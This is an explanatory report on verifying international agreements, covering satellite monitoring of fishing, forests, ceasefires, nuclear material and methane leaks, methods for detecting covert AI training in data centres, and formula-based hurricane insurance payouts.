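Larger ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit, uses machine learning to tell from a ship's track whether it is fishing. A crew that wants to hide can switch the transmitter off, so the organisation also searches for ships by radar:

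1. Software looks for bright points in satellite radar images, which work at night and through clouds.
2. From the signals sent before and after the image, it estimates where every broadcasting ship was at that moment.
3. It pairs ships with points. Any point left over is an untracked vessel.
4. A neural network estimates how long the vessel is and whether it is probably a fishing boat.

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public AIS tracking data between 2017 and 2021. Their radar method detected more than 95 percent of ships over 50 metres long and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell sharply for smaller boats. Being untracked is not proof of a crime, because many countries do not require AIS on fishing boats and some boats report their position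 only to their own government. Radar images also don't show a vessel's name or flag, so identifying it may require a patrol boat.

Radar would rarely miss the biggest mackerel trawlers, which are over 60 metres long. But the quota limits the weight of the catch, which no satellite can measure, so inspectors still have to weigh the fish in port. Cameras on board can help them find out what a crew threw back into the sea. From 2028, the EU will require cameras on boats of 18 metres or more that pose a high risk of illegal discarding.

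Clearing a forest is harder to hide, because the cleared area is still visible at the next satellite pass. Reiche and colleagues tested a radar system in the Congo Basin in 2021 and found that it detected about 95 percent of clearings of at least 0.2 hectares, and that almost 98 percent of its alerts were correct. This accuracy comes partly from using later images to confirm each alert. The system cannot show whether the logger had a permit, so a forest treaty would also need an up-to-date map of who may cut where.

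Ceasefires are among the hardest agreements to monitor, because a shot is over in an instant and each side has a reason to blame the other. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had monitors, cameras and drones in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2022, and recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone. Its monitors often heard explosions without seeing who had fired, and jamming and gunfire interfered with their drones. The fighting continued despite this record. AI can search images for tanks and artillery, but armies seldom publish their software's error rates, and they have long experience with camouflage and decoys.

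### What stays out of sight

Sensors can work inside a building if its owner lets someone install them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on such access to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count and weigh material, attach seals, take samples and review footage from their own cameras. They aim to notice within a month if 8 kg of unused plutonium, about enough for one bomb, goes missing.

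Measuring what a treaty regulates can be difficult even when inspectors have full access. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. A 1 percent error in the yearly measurements would be 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that inspectors are trying to detect. They therefore need seals, cameras and frequent checks as well as accurate scales. The International Atomic Energy Agency has tested machine learning for searching camera footage, which can save inspectors time but doesn't help in rooms without cameras.

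States can also withdraw their consent to inspections. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That contains more than ten times the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors then lost access to the damaged sites, and by November the agency reported that it could no longer account for the material there.

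Biological weapons are even harder to observe, because a dangerous project may need only a few people in an ordinary laboratory, with the same equipment that others use to make vaccines. Such a project has no equivalent of a missile silo to photograph, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Computing poses a similar problem, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not the work its chips are doing.

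Sensors cannot record intentions either. In the winter of 2021–22, commercial satellites photographed in great detail the Russian troops gathering around Ukraine. Many governments and analysts saw the images and still did not expect a full invasion. AI might compare a build-up with thousands of earlier exercises, but only a few people may know about the decision to attack until the last moment.

Sometimes satellite images exist but people cannot get them. For more than two decades, American law kept companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign sellers, which in practice meant a resolution limit of two metres until 2020. A treaty needs a guaranteed supply of data, preferably from companies in several countries.

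### Why most alarms can be false

When violations are rare, as they usually are, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 sites are violating a treaty, and a detector flags 95 percent of those sites and 1 percent of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.5 violating sites and 99.9 compliant ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms will be real.

In general, if *p* is the share of sites in violation, *d* the share of violations that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent sites that it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

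*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Because *p* is so small, the result depends much more on *f* than on *d*. Perfect detection (*d* = 1) would raise the chance only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent, while cutting *f* to 0.1 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

The UN's methane model has the same problem. Its test set had 43,529 images, of which 1,813 showed a plume. The model found 79 percent of the plumes and flagged 8 percent of the other images, producing about 1,430 correct alarms and 3,340 false ones. Only about 30 percent of the alarms were right, even though plumes were about 40 times as common as violations in the example. A stricter setting would flag only 1 percent of images without a plume. About 72 percent of alarms would then be right, but the model would find only 58 percent of the plumes. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues chose the looser setting because analysts check every alarm before anyone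 sends a notice.

A second check can remove most false alarms if it is independent of the first. In the example with 10,000 sites, a second sensor with the same error rates would examine the 109 flagged sites and confirm about 9.0 of the 9.5 real violations, but only 1.0 of the 99.9 false alarms. About 90 percent of the remaining alarms would then be real. However, the two checks together would miss about one violation in ten, compared with one in twenty for the first sensor alone.

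Independence is difficult to achieve. Two programs that examine the same image can both mistake a bright rock or the edge of a cloud for gas. If the second sensor repeats 30 of the 99.9 false alarms, only about 23 percent of the confirmed alarms are real. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025), which describes another of the UN's methane models, reports that combining several models removed over 74 percent of false detections. In the example, that reduction would still leave about 26 false alarms for every 9 or 10 real ones. Human analysts who look at the same image are not fully independent either. A satellite with a different kind of sensor would be a better check, and a person at the site with a gas camera would be better still.

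This is why AI makes inspections more useful but does not replace them. With the detector, inspectors can visit 109 sites and expect to find nine or ten of the 10 violators, instead of visiting all 10,000 sites to find them. But if the detector repeats its search every week and its errors vary at random, it will produce about 5,200 false alarms a year. That is tolerable when following one up means a phone call to a gas company, but not when it means sending foreigners into a military base. An inspection under the test-ban treaty would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council, and few governments would use up goodwill on an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being right.

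States could agree beforehand on a series of steps for responding to alarms. A first alarm might lead to a closer look by another satellite, a second to a request for an explanation, and only a third to a visit. A government asked for an explanation would then not have to treat the request as an accusation.

### Who owns the sensors

Evidence that convinces one government may not convince its rival, which will want to know where it came from. Since the 1970s, arms-control treaties have relied on national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state can use without the other side's permission. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's systems or deliberately hide activities from them. This suited two countries that both had such satellites, but states without them have to take the owner's word for what they show. According to PISM,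 outsiders cannot rule out a mistake about the alleged Chinese test unless Washington declassifies its reports in full, which might show China how to hide tests better.

The test-ban network avoids some of this difficulty. When it is complete, 89 countries will host its facilities. Every signatory can get the data and analyse it independently, and the organisation that runs the network leaves the conclusions to governments. But the host country still controls each site. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile range released radioactivity, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data. Russia replied that sending data was voluntary, which was true because the treaty was not in force.

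Commercial satellite images are available to more buyers, but the satellites' owners are also subject to government control. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through a US government programme. A state that relied on such images to check whether a ceasefire was holding could lose them if its relations with Washington worsened.

Sometimes both sides prefer to have an outsider do the monitoring. After Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their forces in the Sinai in 1975, American civilians ran ground sensors in two mountain passes and reported intrusions to both governments. They continued until January 1980, when Israel pulled back east of the passes under its peace treaty with Egypt. The arrangement worked because the task was narrow and both governments trusted the United States enough. China and the United States would have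 trouble finding a third party that both trusted and that had comparable technical means.

### Faked evidence

Governments have disputed satellite images for decades, and AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce. In 2014 the Russian defence ministry published satellite images to support its account of how Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 came down over Ukraine. The investigative group Bellingcat concluded that the ministry had misdated and altered them. In June 2021, false ship-tracking (AIS) signals showed the British destroyer HMS Defender approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it moored in Odesa. The webcam was independent of the ship's transmitter, so whoever forged the signals would have had to fake the video separately.

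If a sensor signs each file with a secret key, as a secure chip does in attestation, any later change to the file can be detected. The CTBTO's stations already sign their data this way. But a signature doesn't prove that what the sensor recorded was genuine. A state could still put decoy tanks in front of a camera that works properly, or extract the key from a camera on its own territory and use it to sign fake images. States have more reason to cheat if a reading automatically triggers a payment.

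States must also accept the analysis, which is harder when an AI model has made it. The UN's methane system can share more evidence than an intelligence agency usually can. Sentinel-2 and Landsat images are public, and UNEP is releasing key datasets and code, so a government that disputes an alert can have its own experts repeat the analysis. Each alert also includes a picture of the plume, the estimated leak rate and the number of earlier detections at the same place.

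### From an alert to a repair

Methane also shows that a successful detection may lead to little action. Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that MARS sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries between its launch in 2023 and July 2026, and that only 13 percent drew any response. Even a reply to the alert can count as a response. Only 10 countries respond to at least 80 percent of their alerts, the level UNEP wants to reach worldwide by 2030. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the UN had confirmed repairs or other lasting fixes at 46 major sources in 13 countries.

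One leak can cause many alerts, so comparing 46 fixes with 5,000 alerts understates the share of leaks that have been fixed. The 2,776 notifications based on the model that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues describe came from 458 sources, or about six per source. If that ratio holds for all alerts, they concern roughly 800 sources, of which about one in 18 has been fixed. The fixed sources include some of the largest.

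One methane leak, at the Hassi Messaoud field in Algeria, had lasted since at least 1999 and released about 27,500 tonnes a year. Researchers had already found it in satellite images from 2021, but it continued for another three years. From June 2024, UN staff sent repeated notices, held training in Algeria and worked with officials the government had named as contacts. The leak stopped on 14 October. In Libya, an operator who received a notice traced the gas to tanks of used drilling mud and removed the source by reusing the mud. In both cases, someone had to read the notice and have the authority to act on it.

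Finding who is responsible for a methane leak can be difficult, because no complete and current database shows who owns each well and pipeline. The International Energy Agency's guide *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* is meant to help governments act on MARS alerts. Some owners presumably understand the alert but would rather not pay for the repair, and MARS has no power to make them pay.

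Satellite alerts have reduced deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon because officers with the power to fine people act on them. Brazil has used the alerts since 2004 to send environmental police to illegal clearings. The economists Assunção, Gandour and Rocha found that police imposed fewer fines where clouds had blocked the satellites' view than where the sky had been clear, and that more deforestation followed in the cloudy places.

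The United States had a comparable rule for methane. Under the Super Emitter Program, approved outside groups could report large leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency, and operators then had to investigate within days. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* reports that in October 2026 the agency announced it would propose abolishing the programme. Satellites will still detect American leaks, but operators may no longer have to investigate them.

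## Can states check what another country's computers are doing?

States can find most large data centres from space, but they have no reliable way to check what another government's chips are computing. Researchers made progress on this in 2026, but almost all of it was on single chips, in simulations or on paper.

Checking is difficult partly because the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden purposes. Unlike a missile treaty, which can ban the missiles themselves, a treaty on AI development would have to allow the chips and restrict how their owners use them. The *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that most chips that run finished AI models can also train new ones. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone, and wants governments to be able to agree on limits. A data centre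 that answers customers' questions by day could train a banned model at night, leaving a file but no physical product for inspectors to weigh or photograph.

The other difficulty is secrecy. Inspectors would learn most by examining the code, the training data and the model itself. But few governments would give a rival's inspectors access to a leading model, because it is very expensive to make and can be copied for almost nothing.

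Agreements on AI development show both problems. A treaty might limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model, which is a rough measure of how capable the model will be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set strict limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at that speed could reach the lowest limit in two years. Reaching the highest limit in the same time would take about 16,000 chips.

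### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what inspectors would have to establish before they could say that a state was complying:

1. The work that the state declares is what it says it was. For example, a certain model really did come from the data and code in the declaration.
2. The declared work follows the rules, such as a rule that every model must pass certain safety tests before its release.
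3. The known data centres did nothing else.
4. There are no hidden data centres, and no large collections of chips scattered over many places.

A state that wants to cheat will look for whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so strong checks on three do little to make up for weak checks on the fourth. It could also cheat a little on several at once, which is harder for inspectors to plan for.

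Inspectors can check what a known data centre did by accounting for its chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can explain 95 percent of them, about 4.4 million remain unexplained. If training runs at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, those hours would be enough to train six models at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, but less than 1 percent of what a model at the 10<sup>27</sup> limit needs. The same inspection could therefore be adequate for a treaty with the higher limit and useless for one with the lower limit.

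Baker and colleagues consider only computing work that requires thousands of advanced chips for several months. Anything much smaller could be indistinguishable from measurement error, and searching for it would intrude on ordinary businesses and even personal computers. They also leave open whether limiting large-scale work would make anyone safer, since a state could comply with a badly chosen rule and still build something dangerous.

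### Six layers of verification

The same report, written mostly at the research organisation RAND, identifies six sources of evidence, which it calls layers:

1. Security features in the chips could keep traces of what each chip does, for confidential analysis later. They would give inspectors the fullest view, but states may not trust the companies that supply the chips, and existing chips that are not secure enough might need replacing.
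2. Network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, while the strongest would need new hardware next to the chip.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, could help estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors would then re-run samples of the declared work and check that the total adds up. This also works with existing chips, but it depends on unsolved technical problems and on a separate set of computers that both sides trust.
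4. Whistleblower programmes are simple, have precedents and could start now. How well they work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.
5. Interviews with staff are also simple and familiar, but people can lie. Better lie detection might help, and governments could abuse it.
6. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent. What they find is hard for third parties to check, and nobody knows how much they would miss.

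Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and they outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done.

If three independent layers each missed 30 percent of violations, only 2.7 percent would get past all of them. The three layers that rely on people are less independent than this, because a small, carefully chosen team could keep a secret from whistleblower hotlines, interviewers and foreign spies. This makes the technical layers more important than their current state suggests.

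### Letting inspectors in

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. These inspections could start almost immediately, while most of the report's other methods need years of research first.

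Cameras show that the chips are still there but not what they are computing, so Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to anything outside the group. A 1,000-word chatbot answer takes up a few kilobytes, whereas one complete update to a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The slow link would therefore let the chips serve customers but not join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors could confirm this by looking at the cables, without seeing any code.

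This may not work for long, because developers are learning to train models with much less communication between computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart themselves list such distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

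*Verification for International AI Governance*, a longer study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), makes deliberately unfavourable assumptions: training can be spread across many small data centres with little loss, algorithms may improve rapidly, and treaties may have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. Under these assumptions, states could not verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Compliance with rules about AI inside weapons would still be hard to verify after that.

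In the Oxford design, equipment at the data centre produces cryptographic fingerprints of the data and code that the chips use. The equipment could be secure enclaves in the chips or new devices on the network. Later, the owner sends the real data to a neutral data centre that the two sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, check whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

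Harack and colleagues would rather add devices outside the chips than design new features into them. Companies might be able to develop the devices in as little as several months, and could make them with older manufacturing methods that both sides can observe. New chips would take several years to design and spread. A rival would also have to trust much of the chip without being able to check it, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

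Human inspectors have an important role in both reports. For Scher and Thiergart, they could replace devices that nobody has built yet, while in the Oxford design they check that the devices are genuine and that nobody has bypassed them. Either way, the host country has to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment now, so that inspections are easier to accept later.

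If every other check fails, inspectors can confirm that the chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten count on this fallback, and it is probably the most reliable check anyone has proposed. But switching off the chips also stops all permitted work, so a government would accept it only in an emergency.

### Recognising training from the outside

In 2026, several teams tested whether inspectors could recognise training without reading any code. Training leaves traces because it involves more than running a model. After the model produces an output, the computer works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as producing the output. It then updates the parameters.

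Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. A program that learned from the recordings could tell AI training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program. Against new types of disguise, the program was right more than 90 percent of the time on average, but only 43 to 87 percent in the hardest cases. Accuracy also depended on the hardware. A program that had learned on one type of data-centre chip usually did well on another, but one that had learned on chips for home computers was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

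False alarms would be a problem, as they are with methane. The program wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training. If 1 chip in 100 were secretly training, only about a quarter of the alarms would be right. The operator also controls the software that reports the measurements and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-proof reporting, which today's chips do not have.

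Inspectors can avoid this weakness by using their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100, and measured the current 10 million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings, their program distinguished between training, ordinary use of AI and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even when the AI models were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power while the chip updated the model's parameters.

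The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training. The program detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time without having seen that disguise before. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, until the researchers added a rule that raised the rate to at least 98 percent. But they wrote the rule after seeing how this disguise worked, and an operator could respond with a different disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even a successful one would have made cheating more expensive.

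Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asked the simpler question of whether a chip was doing anything other than its declared work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200. The program learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day's recordings, usually within about three seconds.

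There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that appear on many chips together. The true rate in a busy data centre could be much higher or lower, because the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. The AI model in the experiment was tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

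Another weakness of Kimpson's method is that inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. If some training gets into those recordings, the program may treat training as normal and stop flagging it, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors should therefore watch the recordings being made and regularly test the program with training they have arranged themselves. They would also need to record on several days, because in a rough check, the program used recordings from a single session and flagged 29 percent of the same kind of permitted work on other days.

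Metering a data centre's main power supply would be much simpler than clamping a probe to every chip. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, typically about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

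When training was not concealed, five minutes of power readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The most effective concealment method tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small tests, concealing training this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. A state might accept this for a model it badly wanted. The power readings all came from a simulation, so the program has not yet been tested in a real data centre, where other machines may have regular power patterns of their own.

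### How much computing a power meter can miss

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing took place, which is what a limit on operations requires. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the equation

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

where *P* is the power that the meter shows, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation takes, and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling. The inspectors see only *P*. The trouble is that *r* varies a lot with the kind of calculation and the chip's settings, both of which the operator controls.

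Suppose the declared work could use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, and the meter shows 100. If the work used only 80, the other 20 units went into something else. If each hidden operation uses at least half a unit, the operator could have carried out up to 40 of them without the total looking suspicious. Re-running the declared work themselves helps inspectors narrow the range of 80 to 100, which lowers this maximum.

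Kimpson and colleagues measured the actual ranges on Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could have done at full speed. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It is a cautious upper limit, but the team also built a schedule of work that actually hid at least 41 percent.

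If inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent. At a site with 10,000 chips, that is the capacity of 590 chips, slightly more than the unexplained 5 percent in the earlier example. Power meters could then support a treaty with a high limit on training, but not one with a low limit. Inspectors would also need the trusted data centre for re-running work, which is much harder to build than a meter.

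### Checking everything that leaves the building

Inspectors could also focus on the data going in and out, since a secretly trained model is of little use elsewhere if it can't leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed for this. It would sit on every cable between the chips and the outside world and compute a hash, or fingerprint, of everything that passes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would have to keep the original data.

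Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random. The operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check that the data fit the hashes and could have come from the declared work. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999<sup>3200</sup>) of finding at least one false record, no matter how much data the site sends.

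The two governments would not have to trust the same processor. Part of the design uses glass splitters that divide the light in an optical fibre, so the operator gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive and can confirm that it contains only hashes. Where the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together so that neither can choose the outcome.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration model in a few months. They have published only a design, so there are no results on its accuracy. Storage could be expensive. They assume that each token a chatbot sends carries about 200 bytes of packaging. At 400,000 tokens a second, roughly the output of one rack of Blackwell chips, that comes to about 7 terabytes a day before compression. Someone must also make sure that no other cable or transmitter leaves the building. The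 secure facility must be able to reproduce a model's answers almost exactly, which is still difficult.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

These checks work only in data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail, because hidden sites get harder to find as dangerous models need less computing. They describe how data centres of different sizes look from outside. The last row of the table uses power figures from Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

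| Size, in H100 chips or their equivalent | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |
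| 16 | 26 kilowatts, including cooling | Probably nothing unusual; it uses as much power as about 20 American homes |

In one test, a program that searched for data centres in satellite images recognised all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single study, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in this test. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state makes some effort to hide them.

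Sales records offer another rough check. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million with no known owner. A million chips is still about 60 times the number needed to reach the 10<sup>27</sup> limit in two years, although these chips probably belong to a great many owners.

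Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites, at least within a country that cooperates. Parshall examined whether the United States could find a site with 16 chips, the largest group that could go unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use as much power on average as such a site. Most businesses also use far less power at night, while AI training runs around the clock. Of 796 larger buildings with measured data, only six had similarly steady use. A site with its own meter would therefore stand out.

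Utilities already do something similar. Illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. The utility reduced the theft by more than 80 percent after comparing the power that entered each part of the network with the power customers paid for.

A site that shares a meter with a much larger business would not show up in this way, so inspectors would have to visit likely buildings. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make now. The number is manageable because inspectors need to find only one site to learn that a hidden network exists. Spreading a training run over many small sites therefore makes the network easier to discover, even though each site is harder to notice. Inspectors would have to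 visit 475,000 of 500,000 buildings to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single hidden site, but only about 15,000 to have the same chance of finding at least one of 100.

Parshall's findings seem to contradict those of Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect power monitoring to fail for small sites. Much of the difference comes from who holds the data. Parshall mainly considers private groups hiding from a government that has access to the whole country's grid. A rival state would have only satellites and spies unless that government shared its electricity records, and a government running hidden sites could falsify the records first. Inspectors would therefore need their own meters on the grid. Parshall proposes monitoring local power lines, and the United States alone has roughly 200,000 of them. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

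### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

They could then check its location remotely. A server sends the chip a request that only this chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after *t* seconds can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 km, and several servers together can narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million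 to set up and run for several years.

The check relies on a secret key inside the chip. MIRI warns that current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key, after which another device could answer in the chip's place. Inspectors would therefore still have to visit some of the chips.

Tracking is most useful for chips that have not been made yet. The millions already in use would have to enter the system through declarations and searches. Old chips will gradually wear out or become too slow to matter, but better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. If algorithms improve faster than old chips disappear, untracked chips could become a bigger problem over time.

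### How ready the methods are

Ansari (2026) and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) both reviewed the whole field, but they disagree about where it is weakest. Ansari rated 20 methods and found that those most necessary for treaties, such as counting operations on the chip and proving how a model was trained, are among the least mature. Such features could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Koopmanschap and Barten see hidden sites as the main problem. They are much less worried about known data centres, because inspectors can always have the chips there switched off.

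Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking technically sufficient today, because governments could stop production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. But Ansari says that registries and remote location checks still need engineering work, and that versions with strong protection against tampering need research. Ansari's stricter standard seems more realistic for rival states. Halting the world's chip production may be technically possible, but a treaty can't depend on it for everyday compliance.

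Part of Ansari's review is already out of date. In April, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested whether programs could still recognise training when the operator tried to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June, and three more followed in the autumn.

The table shows how developed each method was as of December 2026. "Prototype" includes methods that researchers had tested only on single chips or in simulations.

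| Method | Readiness | Main thing still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Deployable now | Consent from the host |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Deployable now | Evidence of how much they would catch |
| Satellite searches for sites above 10 megawatts | Deployable now | A way to find smaller or well-hidden sites |
| Searches of electricity data for small sites | Prototype for AI, though utilities use similar methods against theft | Data that the inspected government can't falsify |
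| Registries and location checks for chips | Prototype | Protection for the chips' secret keys, and records of older chips |
| Recognising training from a chip's own measurements | Prototype | Tamper-proof reporting |
| Recognising undeclared work from a chip's power cable | Prototype | Tests on many chips and large models |
| Recognising training from a building's power supply | Prototype, in simulation only | Tests in a real data centre |
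| Fingerprinting all traffic in and out | Unbuilt | A working device and exact replay of AI outputs |
| A neutral data centre for re-running declared work | Unbuilt | A site and machines that both sides trust |
| Secure counting of operations on the chip | Unbuilt | Years of development, then new chips in most data centres |

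## Can an agreement carry itself out?

Even when inspectors can show that a state has broken an agreement, governments often hesitate to punish it because doing so is awkward and can harm their own interests. They could instead agree on the consequences beforehand and let software carry them out, as already happens with certain payments. But software can act only on what the parties have placed under its control, and rivals would have to hand over a great deal before it could carry out the terms they care about most.

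### Insurance that pays by formula

Some governments in the Caribbean and Central America already receive money this way after a hurricane. They buy insurance from the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a pool that began in 2007. The policies are parametric, which means that the payment depends on measurements of the storm and not on an inspection of the damage. CCRIF's *SPHERA* describes the model behind the hurricane policies:

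1. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) supplies the storm's track, pressure and other characteristics.
2. The model calculates the strongest wind and the highest storm surge at each place in the country.
3. It looks up what stands there in a database of buildings, roads, power plants and crops, which also gives the cost of replacing them.
4. For each type of building, a damage curve gives the share of its value that such a wind or flood would destroy. The sum over the whole country is the modelled loss.
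5. The policy turns the modelled loss into a payment.

The last step depends on numbers that the government chooses when it buys the policy. The attachment point *A* is the loss at which payments start, and the exhaustion point *E* is the loss at which they reach their maximum. For a modelled loss *L* between the two, the pool pays a fixed share *c* of the loss above *A*, or *c*(*L* − *A*). If *A* is $100 million, *E* is $500 million and *c* is 20 percent, the pool pays $40 million for a modelled loss of $300 million, and the maximum payment for any storm is $80 million.

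Hurricane Melissa reached south-western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 295 km an hour. Three days later, CCRIF (2025) announced a payment of $70.8 million, the largest in its history, without sending anyone to assess the damage. It advanced $8 million of this on 3 November.

Jamaica also had a policy covering heavy rain, which is harder to measure. CCRIF's *Covered Area Rainfall Event* (2025) compares the six data sources for this policy, two satellite estimates and four weather simulations. One satellite estimate put the heaviest rainfall at 300 to 400 mm, while one simulation put it at 1,200 to 1,400 mm. The sources also differed on which parts of the island had the most rain. The policy averages the losses that the six sources imply, so nobody had to decide which source was right. Jamaica received another $21.1 million. CCRIF reports that both payments arrived within 14 days.

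Together they came to $91.9 million, about 1 percent of the damage. Jamaica Observer's *CCRIF describes Hurricane Melissa as “most defining event” of 2025* (2026) puts the damage at over $9 billion. The insurance is meant to supply cash quickly, not to rebuild the country.

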